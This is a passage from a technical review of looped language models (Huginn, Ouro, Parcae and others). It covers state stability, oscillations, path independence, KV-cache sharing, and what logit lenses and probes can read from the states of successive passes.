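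The 0.24 for Huginn doesn't mean that its states shrink to a quarter with every pass. Blayney and colleagues point out that the formula assumes nothing normalises the residual stream, whereas Huginn normalises it at every layer. The compression matters as well as the injection, because *Parcae* shows that A is still the identity matrix when a model simply adds e to the state.

Even in models that fit the formula, a small A doesn't guarantee that the state settles, because R also depends on the state. In Buehlmaier's untrained networks, a carry below 1 keeps the state bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists, but the state may never reach it. With a carry of 0.3, one network in ten was still moving after 20,000 passes. With a carry of 0.9, the share rose with network width, from under a fifth at 32 channels to 29% at 256. A fixed point can also be stable even when the carry exceeds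 1 in some channel, if R offsets it.

A is still a useful control. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model that replaced A with a single number ρ, fixed in advance. Training used about eight passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the state's size and prediction quality stayed steady up to 128 passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse beyond the trained depth. Since the models otherwise had almost the same design and training, this is good evidence that the carry-over caused the difference.

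Normalising the state between passes is harder to judge. Ouro does so with the same module that prepares the state for the output head. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports that removing this step from a model trained with it breaks the model within a few passes, and attributes the failure to the mismatch between training and use. So a trained block can depend on a normalisation step that it might not have needed if trained without one.

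### The same stages in every pass

Ordinary transformers tend to do different kinds of work at different depths, which researchers call stages of inference. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the most useful summary of the text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that a looped model repeats these stages in each pass, rather than spreading them over all its passes with mixing in the first and refinement in the last.

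The measure of mixing was how evenly each layer spreads its attention over the available tokens. The resulting profile of a pass, together with any prelude and coda, had a correlation with an ordinary model's profile of 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama and 0.81 for Parcae, but only 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Huginn also repeats its own profile in every pass, though that profile doesn't resemble an ordinary model's.

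Blayney and colleagues suspect that Huginn's profile differs from an ordinary model's because Huginn normalises at every layer, which prevents the few extremely large values that drive these stages in other models. When they switched off the layer component that produces such values in the retrofitted Llama, its profile also stopped resembling an ordinary model's. The larger Ouro model is unplanned evidence that training history matters. Its developers made it by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers, and it goes through the stages twice in each pass.

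In models with a coda, the coda can handle the last stage. Ouro has no coda, so each pass ends with a state close to a prediction of the next token. To test this, Blayney and colleagues applied the output head after every layer on multiple-choice questions. In Ouro's later passes, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle layers and rose again at the end. The early layers of a new pass evidently convert the prediction back into a form that the middle layers can use. In Huginn, the accuracy of a classifier trained to pick the right answer from the states rose over roughly the first ten passes and then levelled off.

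So the second pass mostly repeats the first from a better starting state, rather than moving on to new kinds of work. In models that settle, this repetition continues unchanged for as many passes as anyone has tried. Orbits barely affect it. For the GSM8K question with the largest orbit in Huginn, one attention measure varied somewhat, and the others stayed nearly constant. In Ouro, the stages themselves shift once the model runs well beyond four passes, which fits the loss of accuracy described earlier.

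### Equal accuracy, different motion

The architecture doesn't fully determine how the state moves. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny looped networks, most with a state of 16 numbers, to decide whether a signal was positive or negative. In some trials the signal disappeared halfway, and the network had to keep its decision. All 15 networks in the main experiment reached 100% accuracy.

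Kim then examined how a network's fixed point for one decision changes as the evidence for the opposite decision grows. In some networks, the fixed point disappeared once the evidence was strong enough, and the state moved to the other decision. In one network, the fixed point remained but became unstable because a pair of complex eigenvalues crossed the unit circle. The eigenvalues at the crossing were 0.9886 ± 0.1504i, which corresponds to a rotation of about 8.6 degrees per pass, or a full circle in about 42 passes. With slightly stronger evidence, the state circled the fixed point without settling, and it left for good only once the evidence was 29% stronger than at the crossing.

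Ten networks were trained with the same setup but different random starting weights. In five the fixed point disappeared, in one the state circled, in one the fixed point survived throughout, and three had only one fixed point to begin with. The type of motion was usually recognisable early in training, long before the error stopped falling. Networks without an orbit did equally well, so the task didn't require one, though the circling network may still have used its own.

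The difference affects how many passes a problem needs. Where the fixed point disappears, a problem four times closer to the threshold takes twice as many passes. For a typical mix of problems, Kim derives that the share still unsolved after N passes is proportional to 1/N², so doubling the passes cuts that share to a quarter. Measurements on seven networks fit this prediction well, but no such rule holds for the circling network.

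These networks also show that looking only at the linear part is not enough. Kim fixed the linear part's spectral radius at 0.90, but the leading eigenvalues of the full Jacobian still reached or crossed the unit circle.

Some training methods discourage one kind of instability, in which an eigenvalue leaves the unit circle at 1. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, who describe this as the usual way such networks lose stability, train their model directly at its fixed point, which brings the factor (I − J)⁻¹ into the training signal. This factor grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches 1, so gradual training can hardly push an eigenvalue out of the circle there. But a complex pair leaves the circle elsewhere. Kim's pair crossed at a distance of 0.15 from 1, where the corresponding factor is only about 7, so training at the fixed point would do little to prevent orbits.

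A stable fixed point isn't necessarily useful either. One of Buehlmaier's symbol-relay networks, trained with exactly eight passes, was 100% accurate after eight passes, 89% after nine, 42% after ten and no better than chance from twelve on. The network had learned to produce the answer before its state settled. Settling took about 60 more passes after the eighth, and the trained output layer couldn't recover the answer from the settled state.

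*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in larger models, which tend to overfit to the number of passes used in fine-tuning. Its remedy includes randomly varying that number, so the state has to become both stable and useful. With this training, extra passes became fully reliable on arithmetic tasks.

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, go further by treating solutions as fixed points from the outset. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, their approach reached over 99% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for a network without loops, using the equivalent of up to 40,000 layers and several random starting states. The gains closely followed how well the states converged. This supports their view for puzzles with a single correct solution, which have a natural end point. Blayney and colleagues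 leave open whether convergence helps or restricts reasoning in language models.

### Does oscillation compute anything?

An oscillating state could be carrying out part of the calculation or could be a leftover that fades slowly after the calculation has finished. Park and Rusch (2026) tested both possibilities in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*. They cite Huang and colleagues and Blayney and colleagues for the observation that states can keep moving after the steps have become small.

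FPRM and HRM are two small looped networks that solve puzzles. Near a solution, FPRM's slowest motion flips from one side of the fixed point to the other, turning by almost exactly 180 degrees per update. HRM's slowest motion is a spiral that turns by about 4 degrees per update.

To analyse the effect, Park and Rusch split the displacement from the solution into an oscillating part u and a remainder v:

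u_(t+1) = S u_t

v_(t+1) = M v_t + C u_t

S and M describe how each part evolves by itself, and C describes how the oscillation disturbs the remainder. If u fades more slowly than v would alone, v also fades at the slower rate. For example, if v alone shrank to 80% of its size with each update, it would reach a thousandth of its original size after 31 updates. If the oscillation shrinks only to 95% of its size with each update and keeps feeding into v, v takes about 135 updates to shrink that much.

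They checked the prediction by removing u once, near the solution, and letting the unchanged network continue. The networks settled sooner, by about as much as the equations predicted, and FPRM's decoded answer stayed the same. Without the oscillation, the median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer applications in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. The leftover oscillation late in the run therefore delays settling, but most of the settling time remains without it.

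The result was different early in the run. Park and Rusch halved the flipping component of every update in FPRM, starting either before or after the decoded answer stopped changing. As a control, they removed the same amount of movement along a direction that doesn't oscillate.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the oscillation early | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
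| Control, early | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Halve the oscillation late | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

Park and Rusch conclude that the same kind of oscillation can take part in the reasoning at first and become dispensable later. The evidence that it becomes dispensable is strong, but its early role is less certain because the interval for early suppression is wide and overlaps with the control's. Early oscillation may therefore matter only slightly more than other movement of the same size. The test also covered only one puzzle network.

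An oscillation's appearance doesn't show whether it is safe to remove, so the QRR network is designed to make one kind of rotation harmless. QRR treats each token's state as a list of complex numbers and gives the same output if all of them turn by the same angle. It ignores such turns when it checks whether the state has settled. QRR solved 97.9% of the Sudoku puzzles and stopped after a median of 27 updates, while FPRM solved 91.5% and stopped after a median of 122. Counting updates until the raw state stops moving can therefore greatly overestimate how long the useful computation takes.

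Huginn's orbits remain unexplained. Nobody appears to have suppressed the orbit at a token like "3" to see whether the answer changes. The stages of inference persist during an orbit, but that finding comes from measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention, and a number stored in the orbit's phase could change without affecting those measurements.

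## What does the final state still record about the path that led to it?

If a loop reliably reaches the same final state by many different paths, that state alone doesn't show which path the loop took. A looped model that makes good use of extra passes may therefore keep little information about its early ones, though how much it loses depends on how the state moves.

### Path independence and its score

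In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network's computation on an input path independent if it converges to the same limiting behaviour regardless of its current state. If someone disturbs the state halfway through, a path-independent network still converges to the same behaviour, because the disturbed state is just a new starting point.

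They give x_(t+1) = x_t + 1 as an example of a rule that is not path independent. Starting from 0, it reaches 12 after twelve passes, so anyone who knows the start can tell the number of passes from the final value. Their second example, x_(t+1) = (x_t + 1)/2, approaches 1 from any start. From 9 it goes to 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, and from 0 it goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Once x is very close to 1, its value no longer shows where it started or how many passes it has gone through.

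To measure the property in trained networks, Anil and colleagues use an Asymptotic Alignment score. For two inputs, A and B, it works like this:

1. Run the network on each input from its usual start, often all zeros, until the solver finishes. Call the final states a and b.
2. Run the network on A again, but start from b. Run it on B again, but start from a. Call the new final states a′ and b′.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between a and a′ and between b and b′, and take the average.

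The networks in the table either solved mazes or computed a running parity of 64 bits. A score of 1 means that starting from another input's final state did not change the direction of the result. As a check, Anil and colleagues searched for starting states that would disrupt the network's result as much as possible.

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score from the worst start found | Accuracy from that start |
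|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Maze, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Parity, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Parity, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

Across many networks, a high score was associated with high accuracy on problems harder than the training problems, provided the network ran for enough passes. Path-dependent networks got worse when they ran for more passes than in training.

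To test whether path independence causes the improvement, Anil and colleagues retrained twelve parity networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the path-independence score and accuracy, and so did varying the number of passes. A penalty that pushed apart the final states reached from different starts lowered both. This supports a causal link, but the penalty acts on the whole state, including the parts used to produce the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that a network would be less accurate if it kept a record of its path in a separate part of the state.

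The final state can also retain a small record of its path even when the score is high. A cosine similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and the score ignores differences in vector length. Path independence also doesn't require the state to stop changing. Anil and colleagues found that one maze network with a score of 0.99 ended in a repeating cycle, and that a different solver led it to a different cycle. It solved more than 99.9% of the mazes with either solver.

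### What a disturbance leaves behind

We can see what each kind of motion preserves by changing the state once and tracking the difference. The rule x_(t+1) = 0.5x_t + b with b = 3 has a fixed point at 6. If we move x from 6 to 7, the next four values are 6.5, 6.25, 6.125 and 6.0625. The difference from the fixed point is 1/16 after four passes and 1/256 after eight.

In exact arithmetic the difference never reaches zero, so one could still calculate the push from it. But real models round their numbers. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which Huginn's developers used in training, can only represent numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of 1/32. After six passes the difference would be 1/64, half a step, so rounding would soon erase it.

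Under the drifting rule x_(t+1) = x_t + 1, the same push leaves x higher by 1 at every later pass. This record of the push is permanent but ambiguous, because an undisturbed run with one more pass would end at the same value.

A stable cycle preserves some disturbances and loses others. Suppose the state circles a centre at distance r, and each pass turns it by 45 degrees and halves the difference between r and 1. If a push moves the state out to r = 2, r is only 1/256 above 1 after eight passes. A push of 10 degrees forward along the circle doesn't shrink, because the rule doesn't pull the state back to any particular angle. After eight passes the undisturbed state has returned to its starting angle, and the disturbed one is 10 degrees ahead of it. Recovering the 10-degree push from the final state requires knowing the starting angle and the number of passes.

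| Motion | Effect of a push | What the state could record |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on its only fixed point | Shrinks with every pass | Events of the last few passes |
| Settles on one of several fixed points | Shrinks, unless it moves the state into the range of another fixed point | Which fixed point's range the state was in |
| Drifts at a constant rate | Stays the same size | The number of passes plus the total of all pushes |
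| Follows a stable cycle | A change in size shrinks, while a shift along the cycle remains | The total shift along the cycle |

These are inferences from the mathematics, and no experiment has shown that a language model stores information about its earlier passes in a drift or a cycle. In Huginn, well under 1% of tokens drift or cycle noticeably, so only the first row could apply to nearly all tokens.

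### The usual path and this occasion

This argument has a limit, because the weights, the prompt and the starting state together determine the path. Someone could therefore describe the path correctly even if the final state didn't store it. Anyone who knows that x started at 0, that each pass moves it halfway to a fixed target, and that it ended near 6 can work out that it went through 3, 4.5 and 5.25. A model could in principle learn such regularities about itself in training and use them, with the prompt and the final state, to describe its usual path.

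A settled state no longer reflects what happened in a particular run. If a researcher had set x to 100 at the second pass, x would still have ended near 6, and the description "3, 4.5, 5.25" would be wrong. Similarly, a printed timetable gives the correct arrival time when the train is punctual but can't show a delay.

*Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) trains a single step to predict a much later state from the result of the first pass. In tests on Inkling 2 Mini, the step predicts the state after pass 11, and the original block then runs pass 12 on it. On questions that need three steps of reasoning, running this last pass gave better answers than reading the answer directly from a predicted final state, so the block could evidently continue from a state that no earlier pass had produced. Because passes 2 through 11 are skipped, any description the model gave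 of what it did in pass 6 would refer to a pass that never ran.

This is why sensitivity matters for calling a report introspective. Suppose a model reports that it considered Italy in pass 5. The report is evidence of access to pass 5 only if it would have been different had pass 5 gone differently. Otherwise, the model may be right on every ordinary run only because it can infer the answer from the prompt and how such models usually work, as an outsider could. Ordinary runs can't distinguish access from inference, so a test has to change something partway through the run.

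The path can matter for the result even if the final state doesn't record it. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network without a loop to predict a looped model's final state from the encoded prompt. One pass of the looped model then refined the prediction, and the looped model generated the answer as usual. With a 1.6-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 60.0% to 55.5%, and accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 47.9% to 32.9%. The gap grew with model size. Although the prompt determines the final state, a short calculation couldn't fully reproduce what the passes had computed.

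### Huginn keeps about two passes

Geiping and colleagues plotted individual tokens and found that Huginn's fixed points, orbits and drifts look the same from different random starts. They did not measure this path independence with a score, and similar orbits can be out of phase. Two runs could trace the same circle but be at different points on it after the same pass, in which case the phase would still carry some information about the start.

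The start seems to leave some trace in the generated text. In the noise test by Olszowiec and colleagues, Huginn and two similar models coped with the strongest noise, but their answers changed in wording. Word overlap with the undisturbed answers was only between 0.39 and 0.77, where 1 is identical. Generation exaggerates small differences because one changed word alters the context for all the following ones, so the overlap doesn't measure how much of the start remained in the state at any one token.

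The best evidence on what later states keep comes from Wang and Reid's *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). They ran Huginn on a prompt for several of its sixteen passes, then replaced the encoded input with that of a prompt that differed in one word, leaving the state unchanged. The final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 combinations of prompts and timing, even when the switch came at pass 12. This suggests that the state does not work as a store, since a store should have kept an answer it had already computed. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one was close to the top of the model's ranking within about four.

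They also weakened the injected input from a chosen pass on. With the input at three quarters of its original strength, the model still produced its original next token for at least seven of eight prompts. At a quarter or less, it did so for none, even when only the last four passes were affected. When they removed the input from pass 8 on, the correct answer's median rank in the vocabulary fell from 11 at pass 7 to 2,749 one pass later, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

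The weakening test is harder to interpret than the swap test. Huginn was never trained with a faint or missing input, so the collapse could come from the block's inability to process such an input rather than from a lack of memory. The swap test avoids this problem because both inputs are ordinary. Its main limitation is that Wang and Reid tracked only whether the old answer was still readable as a word, so some other trace of the first prompt could have survived without affecting the output.

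For a prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", "Tokyo" is readable in Huginn's state from pass 2 or 3 through pass 16. Wang and Reid conclude that the block keeps recomputing the answer from the injected prompt rather than carrying it over from earlier passes. Finding "Tokyo" at pass 16 therefore doesn't prove that it was there at pass 5. If a researcher replaced it with "Paris" at pass 5 and let the model run on, the later passes would probably restore "Tokyo" and leave no sign of the change.

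### What crosses from one Ouro pass to the next

Ouro doesn't inject the prompt again at each pass, so a later pass at a token can use only that token's previous state and information from earlier tokens. Wang and Reid asked whether a concept keeps the same form from one pass to the next. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the table of rates described earlier, which gives how much a small change in one state changes a later state. They averaged this table over 1,000 prompts, used the average to map an earlier state to a later one, and checked which words the result corresponded to.

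The test prompt is about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", so the model has to infer Italy without seeing the word. "Italy" is present in the middle layers of both the second and the third pass of Ouro-2.6B. But when Wang and Reid used the averaged map to carry the state from the second pass to the third, "Italy" disappeared. The map preserved "Italy" within a single pass, and over a similar distance in an ordinary 64-layer model.

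Wang and Reid attribute this to the conversion described earlier. Each pass of Ouro ends close to a prediction of the next word, and the next pass has to turn that prediction back into a form its middle layers can use. They describe the concept as destroyed and derived again. Their evidence does not fully support "destroyed", because an averaged linear map can miss information that a nonlinear layer could recover. But the third pass does not simply reuse the second pass's representation of Italy.

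Another measurement is how closely the passes are tied to each other. For a single prompt, the effect of two passes on a small change is exactly the product of their separate effects. This may not hold for averages over prompts. Suppose both passes double a change on one prompt and erase it on another. Their average combined effect is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, but the product of their average separate effects is 1 × 1 = 1. These differ because the passes' effects vary together from prompt to prompt.

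In Ouro, the product of averages closely matched the true average, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00. In Huginn, the similarity was between 0.25 and 0.84. Wang and Reid infer that each Ouro pass gives the next a self-contained summary, while Huginn's passes remain entangled. The swap test found a memory of about two passes, so this difference doesn't mean that Huginn keeps a longer history. In both models, the next pass has the same formal access to the latest state. The measurement shows only whether successive passes' responses to a change are correlated across prompts.

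The most direct test would be to save h_5 and h_20 from many runs and train a decoder to reconstruct h_5 from h_20, but no published study appears to have done this. A decoder could guess much of h_5 from the prompt alone, so only h_20's improvement on that guess would count as a record of the path. The test would also need runs of the same prompt to differ, and Huginn's random starts or small disturbances at pass 5 would provide that variation.

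### Keeping only the last pass's cache

If a settled state makes the path to it irrelevant, later tokens should not need the keys and values from earlier passes. Huang, Shi and colleagues tested this with terminal cache sharing, in which each finished token keeps only the keys and values of its last pass, and every pass at a new token reads those. Their models have one layer before the loop, two in it and one after it. With five passes, a full cache holds keys and values for 1 + 2 × 5 + 1 = 12 layers, and a shared cache holds them for 4. Huginn's cache budget is less restrictive and keeps the last few passes.

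A toy case shows when sharing the final state should work. Let an earlier token's state y move halfway towards 6 with each pass, and let a later token's state x move halfway towards y. Both start at 0. Normally x follows the changing value of y, but with sharing it uses y's final value, 6, from the first pass. After five passes, x is 4.88 without sharing and 5.81 with it. After ten, it is 5.94 and 5.99. Both versions approach 6, but their results differ noticeably if the model stops after five passes.

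Huang, Shi and colleagues prove the general version. Let d_t be the distance between the later token's normal state and its state with sharing, and let c_t be the distance between the earlier tokens' cache at pass t and their final cache. Then

d_(t+1) ≤ κd_t + βc_t

Here κ is the factor by which a pass shrinks differences in the state, and β limits how strongly the cache can affect the result. If κ is below 1 and c_t goes to zero because the earlier tokens settle, then d_t also goes to zero. Both ways of reading the cache therefore give the same prediction in the limit.

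The outcome for the trained models depended on how many passes they made in training. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for 1.6-billion-parameter models, all tested with five passes.

| Passes in training | Full cache | Last pass only |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Random, with Huginn's distribution | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Random, with a learned distribution | 50.3% | 47.9% |

Huang, Shi and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop from 50.6% to 21.2% is far too large to be explained by variation between training runs. They also note that sharing the cache barely affects Huginn's GSM8K score, while Ouro's collapses, which fits the finding that Huginn settles and Ouro doesn't. According to Le and colleagues, Ouro's developers tried a milder version that keeps separate caches for the prompt and shares the last pass's cache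 only for the generated tokens.

*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) suggests that some models fail with a shared cache for a simpler reason than losing a record of the earlier passes. In Parcae models with 140 and 370 million parameters, the states settled at nearly the same points with and without sharing, with an average difference of at most 1.69%. In those with 770 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the states also settled with sharing, but at the wrong points. The error was the same shift for every token, and correcting it restored performance. Such a shift can't contain information about any particular text, so these models were not missing a record of their earlier reasoning. The result also shows that settling is not enough for sharing to work, since the 770-million-parameter model needed the correction even though Blayney and colleagues found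 that a Parcae model of that size settles quickly.

*LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) describes Looped Latent Attention, which stores a compressed version of each token's states across the passes and uses a trained decoder to rebuild every pass's keys and values from it. The same model failed when it reused only the last pass's keys and values, but it had not been trained further to do so. The decoder uses information from every pass, so its success doesn't show that the last state contains the earlier ones.

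Where terminal sharing works, it deletes the keys and values that would let early passes at a new token read early results at previous tokens. Later tokens can therefore use an intermediate result only if it is still present in the last pass. The GSM8K results show that this lowers accuracy only slightly, so the models weren't getting much from the deleted keys and values. Developers also have a reason to delete them, since doing so makes the cache three times smaller.

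### When the end depends on the start

Some looped networks keep a trace of their starting state, and it harms them. One is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the small puzzle network from the experiments on oscillation. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes its two modules, each with its own state. In each cycle, the low-level module updates its state several times in a row, using the puzzle and the high-level state. The high-level state stays constant during the cycle, so it can carry a result unchanged through all the low-level steps.

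HRM's design assumes that the state will reach a fixed point and stay there. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that the trained model violates this assumption. It also finds that a single puzzle can have several fixed points, some corresponding to wrong solutions. The model tends to stay at the first one it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state.

HRM's final state therefore contains some information about the start, because different starts can lead to different end points. With four possible end points, this information amounts to at most two bits, and it includes no details of the steps in between. Dependence on the start also harms the answer, since the puzzle alone should determine the solution. The path-dependent maze network of Anil and colleagues has the same problem more severely. Its end state depended so much on the start that a badly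 chosen one reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Can a loop settle and still keep a record?

Stability and memory conflict only if they involve the same part of the state. For example, a state could hold two numbers, an answer x and a counter c, where each pass replaces x with 0.5x + 3 and adds 1 to c. The answer converges to 6 from any starting value, while c keeps count of the passes. By Anil and colleagues' definition, the answer is path independent but the whole system isn't. A third number could store a result from pass 5 by staying constant after that pass.

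In a real model, the two parts are harder to keep separate. Huginn's rescaling limits how large a counter can grow, just as it limits drifts, and a large counter would leave less room for the answer. A rotating counter would avoid both problems, but it would repeat after a full turn. The block would also have to learn to keep the counter from affecting the answer at passes beyond those it saw in training.

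Geiping and colleagues tried giving Huginn's block the pass number as an extra input. They report that this "interacts badly with path independence" and produced models that couldn't make use of more passes than they had in training. Other looped models have improved when given the pass number, so the conflict may depend on whether the model has to run for longer than it did in training.

In any case, the usual training method does little to encourage such a record. Huginn's training signal reaches back through only the last eight passes, so it never directly rewards pass 5 for leaving something that pass 20 could use. Huang, Shi and colleagues show that near a fixed point, the omitted part of the signal shrinks in the same way as a disturbance. If each pass halves a disturbance, the passes before the last eight account for only 1/256 of the full signal, so including them would add little.

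Sending the training signal back through only the last few passes also makes the loop settle. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained two versions of a model, always with five passes, and then ran them for 64. In the version trained with a signal through all five passes, perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose by more than 25%, or by 21% with a shared cache. In the version with a signal through only the last two, it rose by at most 2%, or at most 3% with a shared cache. Developers adopted this method to save memory during training, but it also favours models whose final states depend little on their early passes.

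## What can an outside observer read from the states of successive passes?

Researchers have used saved copies of the state after each pass to read a looped model's provisional predictions, some concepts that never appear in its text, and signs of whether an answer will be right. The model itself may have no access to this information.

### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. They collect states from many prompts and label each one for a property, such as whether the answer was right. They then fit a vector of weights w so that the score w · h is high for states h with the property and low for the others. The score measures how far a state lies along the direction defined by w. They then test the probe on new prompts.

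The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's own output head to an intermediate state, which gives the words the model would predict if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with a twelve-layer model given the input "A B C A B". The correct next token, C, might enter the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and rank first only at the last layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that the method in effect assumes the remaining layers add nothing. It can therefore mislead when a middle layer stores information in a different format. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this with a trained map for each layer.

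Looped models partly avoid this problem. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that every pass ends at the point where the model normally applies its output layers, so an observer can apply those layers to the state after any pass.

Neither method shows that the model uses what the observer finds. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that a successful logit-lens reading shows only that a state matches the format of the output head, not that later computation depends on it. In one of Wang and Reid's tests, Huginn read a passage and had to name its author. An observer could read the passage's language from Huginn's states every time the task made it relevant, but the model got none of the eight author questions right.

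Failing to find information in a state is also weak evidence that it is absent. Wang and Reid's Jacobian lens measures how strongly a state influences later states, so it can't detect information that the model holds but isn't using. Results depend on the method too. When Huginn had to retain lists of words, one way of scoring the lens recovered 1.8 words and another recovered 3.6.

### Predictions after each pass

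Olszowiec and colleagues decoded predictions from eight looped models after every pass. In six of them, including all four Ouro models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were the top prediction after the first pass and remained so through the later passes. In Huginn, only a third of the tokens had settled after the first pass, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes for 90% to settle.

In the same six models, the predicted probabilities changed mostly after the top word had stopped changing, as the model grew more confident in it. The difficulty of a maths problem barely affected how often the top prediction changed. But most words in a written solution follow from the words before them, so an early prediction of the next word is weak evidence of when the model solved the problem.

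In Ouro-2.6B, Wang and Reid found that "Paris" was the top prediction after one pass when the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable from the end of the second pass, but the full answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth. For a riddle about the country shaped like a boot, only words like "footwear" and "shoe" were readable in the middle layers of the first pass, and "Italy" appeared in the second.

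Another version of the riddle asked which currency that country used before 2002. "Euro" was readable at 259 places in the second pass but only 188 in the last. "Italy" rose from 177 places to 390 over the four passes, and Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". The saved states show a plausible wrong answer becoming less readable, which someone reading only the finished text couldn't see.

### Does Huginn work step by step?

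If passes replace written reasoning, intermediate results might appear in the states in the order a person would write them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this in Huginn. They gave the model sums with three one-digit numbers, told it to answer immediately, and ran it for 16 passes. Huginn got only 19% right.

Lu and colleagues decoded the state after each of the four repeated layers with the logit lens and with the coda lens, which first runs the state through Huginn's coda. The two lenses often gave different results for the same state. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". They suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output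 has to work as input to both the next pass and the coda.

Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step calculation on 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly, using the best layer for each method. If the model calculated 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should become readable before 7. Instead, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final result usually ahead. In most examples their order reversed at around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues say this could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer, but they did not test the idea.

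Huginn's test scores also suggest that its passes can't replace written reasoning. Without written steps, its accuracy on GSM8K maths problems rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, then stopped improving, even with 256. With written steps and 64 passes, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. Writing gives the model more tokens to compute on and text to read back, so the gap doesn't rule out reasoning in the passes.

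Later studies complicate the negative result. Wang and Reid used a separate lens for each pass and could read unspoken concepts in Huginn. For a prompt about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they could read "French" by the third pass. This shows that Huginn can represent an intermediate concept, but not that it worked through the steps in order. For the boot riddle, "Italy" hardly ever appeared, and Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro".

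A model may work through several steps without producing readable intermediate results, so their absence doesn't rule out multi-step reasoning. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a looped model with 30 million parameters, trained only on 2,000 invented facts. The right answer came to rank first on 334 of 340 questions, typically after one pass for one-step questions and four passes for ten-step questions, but the intermediate results could never be read from the output head. In the arrow-following networks of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, the prediction read from the output head moved along the path from pass to pass.

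### Predicting whether an answer will be right

An observer may be able to predict a computation's outcome without being able to follow its steps. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested this on Ouro-RLTT, the reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B after further reinforcement learning that rewarded the sequence of states across its four passes. Kirin trained only probes and left the model's weights unchanged.

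For the main test, Kirin took the states at three layers in all four passes and averaged each over the tokens read. The probe receives these averages as one vector of 3 × 4 × 2,048 = 24,576 numbers, which combines information that no part of Ouro receives all at once.

The questions were small logic puzzles. For example, given that it isn't raining, and that if the valve isn't closed, it is raining, is the valve closed? The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and Kirin sampled four answers to each question.

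In earlier versions of the study, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin then found that on one set of questions, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been checking an answer rather than predicting one. In the November 2026 version, the probe reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excludes answers that have already stated a conclusion. Kirin chose this cut-off without looking at which answers were right. The training and test data had no questions in common.

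The probe's AUROC was 0.758, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. Token confidence, the probability the model had assigned to the words it wrote, reached 0.515. The test covered 412 answers, 45 of them wrong.

A probe could do this well just by detecting hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin therefore built a baseline from token confidence and six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it requires. The baseline scored 0.681 without hidden states, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true improvement could be zero.

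To rule out question difficulty as an explanation, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of pairs. The table also includes a test on GSM8K problems and one on the model before the extra reinforcement learning.

| Model and questions | Pairs | Right answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, second logic set, test questions only | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
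| Ouro-RLTT, second logic set, all questions | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Ouro-RLTT, first logic set | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
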